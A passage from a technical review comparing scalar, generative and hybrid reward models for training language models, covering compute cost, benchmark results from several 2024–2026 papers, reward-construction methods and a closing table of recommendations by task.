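Generating a token also takes longer than reading one, because a model produces tokens one at a time but processes its input in parallel. In Wu and colleagues' tests, an eight-billion-parameter model took 0.117 seconds to compare two responses when it answered with a single token, and 27 seconds when it wrote a judgement first. At those speeds, 15 written judgements in a row would take almost seven minutes and judging all 120 pairs would take 54 minutes, while a scoring head would score the 16 responses in under two seconds. A server that handles many requests at once would shorten the wait for every method.

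Chen and colleagues suggest letting the reward model judge one batch of responses while the policy writes the next. The total time is then the longer of the two stages instead of their sum. This avoids the delay only if judging takes no longer than writing the responses. In the example, the 16 responses contain 5,600 tokens, while comparing every pair produces 120,000 tokens, more than 21 times as many. Even the knockout uses as many tokens as 43 additional responses. On an easy task, a developer might do better to generate those responses and rank them with a scoring head.

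### Comparisons with the same data and backbone

Published scores don't isolate the effect of writing a judgement, because the models also differ in training data and backbone. Chen and colleagues controlled for both by comparing RM-R1 with a version that gives only a verdict. Reasoning raised accuracy on RMB from 65.9% to 73.0%, a larger gain than on the two benchmarks reported earlier. RMB consists largely of everyday requests, so written judgements can help outside mathematics and code. However, the version without reasoning also gave its verdict as text, so this experiment did not test a scoring head.

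In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained a scalar and a generative reward model from the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 backbone, on about 43,000 prompts with two to eight responses each. The scalar model scored each response separately. The generative model read all the responses to a prompt together, wrote criteria and an evaluation of each response, and gave each a score from 0.0 to 10.0.

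On new examples from the same datasets, the scalar model predicted preferences more accurately than the generative one. Its Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, was 0.673, compared with 0.588 for the generative model. If there are no ties, these correspond to 84% and 79% of pairs in the right order. The scalar model was better in all five domains, and its largest lead was in safety (0.929 to 0.758).

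On unfamiliar data, the results were mixed:

| Model | Familiar data, $\tau$ | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Backbone as a judge, untrained | 0.497 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Generative | 0.588 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |

The generative model's lead on RM-Bench comes mostly from mathematics, where it scored 90.9 and the scalar model scored 71.1. Mathematics is one of four equally weighted domains, so the 19.8-point gap accounts for about 5 points of the 5.6-point lead in the average score. On code, the generative model led by 1.4 points.

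PPE's correctness tests show the same split. The generative model scored nearly ten points higher than the scalar model on mathematics, but on code it scored 50.0, no better than guessing, while the scalar model scored 59.5. On following exact instructions, it scored 52.3 and the scalar model 64.1. Training also lowered the generative model's PPE average, which was 67.2 for the untrained backbone. In these results, reasoning helps reliably only in mathematics, although Lee and colleagues present it as a remedy for scalar models' poor performance on unfamiliar data.

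The experiment was also limited because Lee and colleagues ran each method only once. The methods used equal data but different amounts of computation, since the generative model wrote eight judgements of up to 8,192 tokens for every training prompt. The generative model could also compare responses directly, which the scalar model could not, so the gap may not come only from writing out judgements.

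More data can close this gap. Wu and colleagues list an RM-Bench score of 81.6 for the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 version of Skywork-V2, a scalar model trained on 26 million pairs. That is about the same as the generative model's 81.3, but it took roughly 600 times as many training examples. A developer with little preference data therefore has more to gain from written reasoning than one with a dataset as large as Skywork's.

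Lee and colleagues also used each reward model to train a policy for 100 steps, and compared the results with a policy trained using LatentRM, their own hybrid model. A language model judged the answers, with a correction for length. LatentRM's policy won 58.5% of comparisons with the scalar model's policy, 51.5% with the generative model's policy and 56.9% with the original model before this training. With about 1,000 comparisons each, the standard error is around 1.6 points. Training with the scalar model therefore seems to have given no benefit, while the generative model did about as well as the hybrid. Lee and colleagues attribute the scalar model's result to overoptimisation, but a reward model that was inaccurate from the start could give the same result.

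### Why a better ranking may not train a better policy

In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report results less favourable to generative models. They trained both kinds of reward model from small Llama backbones on about 40,000 of NVIDIA's preference pairs. The generative models were much better at ranking responses on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but using their scores as rewards in reinforcement learning helped little more than using the scalar models' scores. The generative models had also learned from human-written explanations that the scalar models didn't get, which slightly biases the ranking comparison in their favour.

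Wang and colleagues think the problem is how developers turn a verdict into a reward. GRPO needs a number for each response, but a pairwise judge only outputs which of two responses is better. Developers usually compare each response with one reference response and use the probability of the verdict token as the reward. After a page of reasoning, the judge assigns nearly all the probability to one verdict, so the reward is close to 0 or 1.

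Suppose a policy generates four responses, and the best three beat the reference. Their rewards are about 1, 1, 1 and 0. After standardisation, the advantages are 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73, so the policy learns to avoid the worst response but not which of the others is best. If all four beat the reference, the rewards differ only through tiny differences in the judge's confidence, which standardisation enlarges. That confidence may have little to do with how much better a response is.

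Their remedy, ranking-based reward construction, counts wins instead of using the probabilities. It compares each response with every other response in its group and gives a reward of 0.1 for each win. With consistent verdicts, the four responses get rewards of 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. Another version compares each response with a fixed set of reference responses from an earlier model. Either version can take a majority vote over several judgements of each pair. If the votes form a loop (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), the method gives priority to the verdicts with the clearest majorities.

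The table shows results for eight-billion-parameter reward models and a Llama policy that reasons before it answers. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench test open-ended chat, and MATH-500 tests mathematics. The second column gives the number of scoring passes or written judgements for a group of eight responses.

| Source of the reward | Passes or judgements | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
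| None (before reinforcement learning) | – | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 |
| Scalar score | 8 | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Generative, probability | 8 | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins within the group | 28 | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Generative, wins against eight references | 64 | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| The same with eight votes per pair | 512 | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

With probabilities as rewards, the generative model beat the scalar one on AlpacaEval 2 but did slightly worse on the other two tests. Counting wins instead improved results on all three. The same pattern appeared with three-billion-parameter reward models and mostly held with a Qwen policy.

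Some of the gain may come from the extra judgements, since the policy learns from 28 comparisons instead of eight. The paper presents reference responses as a way to save comparisons, but comparing eight responses with eight references takes 64 comparisons, more than twice the 28 needed to compare every pair. References save comparisons only if there are fewer of them than half the number of other responses in the group, which means at most three for a group of eight.

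Win counts are also a rough measure of quality, because the best of four responses gets the same lead over the second whether it is slightly or far better. The main results don't include a scalar model whose scores were converted into ranks in the same way, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement requires a generative judge.

The two policy experiments are compatible. Lee and colleagues' generative model scored the responses to a prompt together on a scale with decimals, so it could distinguish between several good ones. Its reward was much closer to a ranking of the whole group than to a comparison with a single reference.

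### Writing a critique before scoring

A hybrid reward model combines a written critique with a scoring head. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024) describes an early version in which another language model writes the critiques and the scalar model reads them alongside the response. Critique-out-Loud, from August 2024, writes the critique with its own backbone, and its scoring head then reads the prompt, the response and the critique. It learns from preference pairs while also learning to imitate a stronger model's critiques. Because it scores each response separately, ranking 16 responses takes 16 critiques, rather than the 120 comparisons needed to compare every pair.

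CLoud scored 82.8 on RewardBench in Chen and colleagues' tables, about ten points below Skywork's first scalar model. Different backbones and data could explain the gap. Lee and colleagues point to a possible weakness in CLoud's training, which is that the scoring head learns from a fixed set of critiques but later receives critiques from a model that has changed during training.

LatentRM trains a writer and a scoring head together. The writer is a language model that first produces a written evaluation of all the responses to a prompt. A second copy of the model, with the scoring head, then takes the responses and the evaluation as input and gives each response a score. Training raises the probability that these scores rank the responses correctly. The writer's reward is the logarithm of that probability, minus the average for eight attempts at the same prompt.

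In a simpler case, the model writes two evaluations of one preference pair. Given the first evaluation, the scoring head scores the chosen response two points higher than the rejected one, which gives the correct order a probability of 0.88 and the evaluation a reward of −0.13. Given the second, it scores the responses equally, for a probability of 0.5 and a reward of −0.69. The average reward is −0.41, so the first evaluation gets an advantage of 0.28 and the second −0.28. RM-R1 would reward both equally if both ended in the right verdict, whereas LatentRM gives a higher reward to the evaluation that led to a higher probability for the correct order.

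Lee and colleagues compared this with a hybrid whose writer instead gets a reward for the ranking it states in its own text:

| Hybrid | Familiar data, $\tau$ | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rewards | 0.706 | 81.7 | 80.1 | 71.9 |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

Both hybrids beat the scalar and generative models on all four measures. Joint training added only 0.2 points on PPE and 1.1 on RM-Bench, in a single run of each method, and LatentRM's policy won 52.0% of comparisons with the other hybrid's. Most of the improvement therefore comes from giving a scoring head written reasoning as input. LatentRM still did worse than the plain scalar model on safety pairs from familiar data ($\tau$ of 0.850 against 0.929) and on PPE's exact instructions (55.4 against 64.1).

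The hybrid doesn't save tokens. In the 16-response example, it would write about 8,000 tokens, and a second model would then read all 13,900 tokens of input and evaluation. The written evaluation is also an unreliable explanation of the final score. Lee and colleagues found that the scoring head often produced the right order when the written scores were wrong. These corrections improve accuracy, but someone reading the evaluation may find arguments for the opposite ranking.

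### Writing only when a quick verdict is uncertain

Wu and colleagues save computation by skipping the written judgement for easy pairs. Their Fast-Slow Thinking model takes two responses and predicts A or B as its first token. If its confidence is high enough, it stops there. Otherwise, the program adds the word "tie" to the input, which prompts the model to write out its reasoning before giving a final verdict. The quick mode is as fast as a scoring head, but it compares the two responses without scoring each one separately.

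The model uses two measures of confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities of A and B. The second is higher when the model gives little probability to other tokens. The model writes a judgement only if both measures fall below their averages for correct answers in the training data. For the eight-billion-parameter model, the average for the first measure is 0.642. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the gap is 0.8, so the model doesn't write a judgement. If the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, the gap is 0.4, and the model writes a judgement only if the second measure is also below its average.

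| Mode (Qwen3, 8B) | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always quick | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 | 77.6 |
| Always written | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 | 84.2 |
| Written when uncertain | 92.0 | 87.9 | 73.0 | 84.3 |
| Tokens saved by the mixed mode | 39.1% | 22.3% | 6.2% | 22.5% |

The mixed mode matches the accuracy of always writing a judgement and uses 22.5% fewer tokens on average. The saving is smaller on harder questions such as those in JudgeBench, where the model is rarely confident. In the token example, a saving of 22.3% would reduce the 120,000 written tokens for every pair to about 93,000, still far more than a scoring head needs.

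The confidence test works well as a filter. The model stopped early on 5,687 of 14,632 cases, and only 214 of those verdicts were wrong. A written judgement would have corrected 64 of them.

Writing sometimes made things worse, however. On JudgeBench, it corrected 25.7% of all verdicts and spoiled 18.1%. Wu and colleagues calculate that always picking the better mode would give 90.3% accuracy there, and they see this as evidence that the modes complement each other. But two unrelated judges with accuracies of 65.1% and 72.4% would include at least one correct verdict about 90% of the time:

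$$1-(1-0.651)(1-0.724)\approx0.904.$$

The high ceiling could therefore arise by chance, and it doesn't show that quick and written judgements suit different kinds of question.

Wu and colleagues call their average of 84.3 across three benchmarks the state of the art. It exceeds the 83.2 of Skywork-V2's scalar model with the same Qwen3 backbone, but they leave the Llama version of Skywork-V2, which averages 89.7, out of their table. They also list a system that sends a reward model's uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The combined system scored 91.6 on RewardBench and 81.9 on RM-Bench. Developers who already have a scalar model could use a similar arrangement without retraining it.

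### Matching the method to the task

The choices in this table follow from the results above but have not been tested as rules. If a program can check the answer, that program should replace either kind of reward model.

| Task | Responses to score | Difficulty | Reasons needed? | Familiar data? | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the best answer in a general chat service | 16 per request | Low | No | Yes | Scalar model |
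| Filter a large preference dataset | Millions | Mixed | No | Mostly | Scalar model, with written judgements for near-ties |
| Train a policy on open-ended requests | Thousands per update | Mixed | No | At first | Scalar model, with regular checks on new responses |
| Train a policy on unfamiliar mathematical problems | 8 to 16 per prompt | High | No | No | Hybrid or generative model that scores the whole group |
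| Choose between two long proofs | 2 | High | Helpful | No | Generative model, run with the proofs in both orders |
| Find out why a policy's answers got worse | A few dozen | Any | Yes | Either | Generative model, with tests of its stated reasons |
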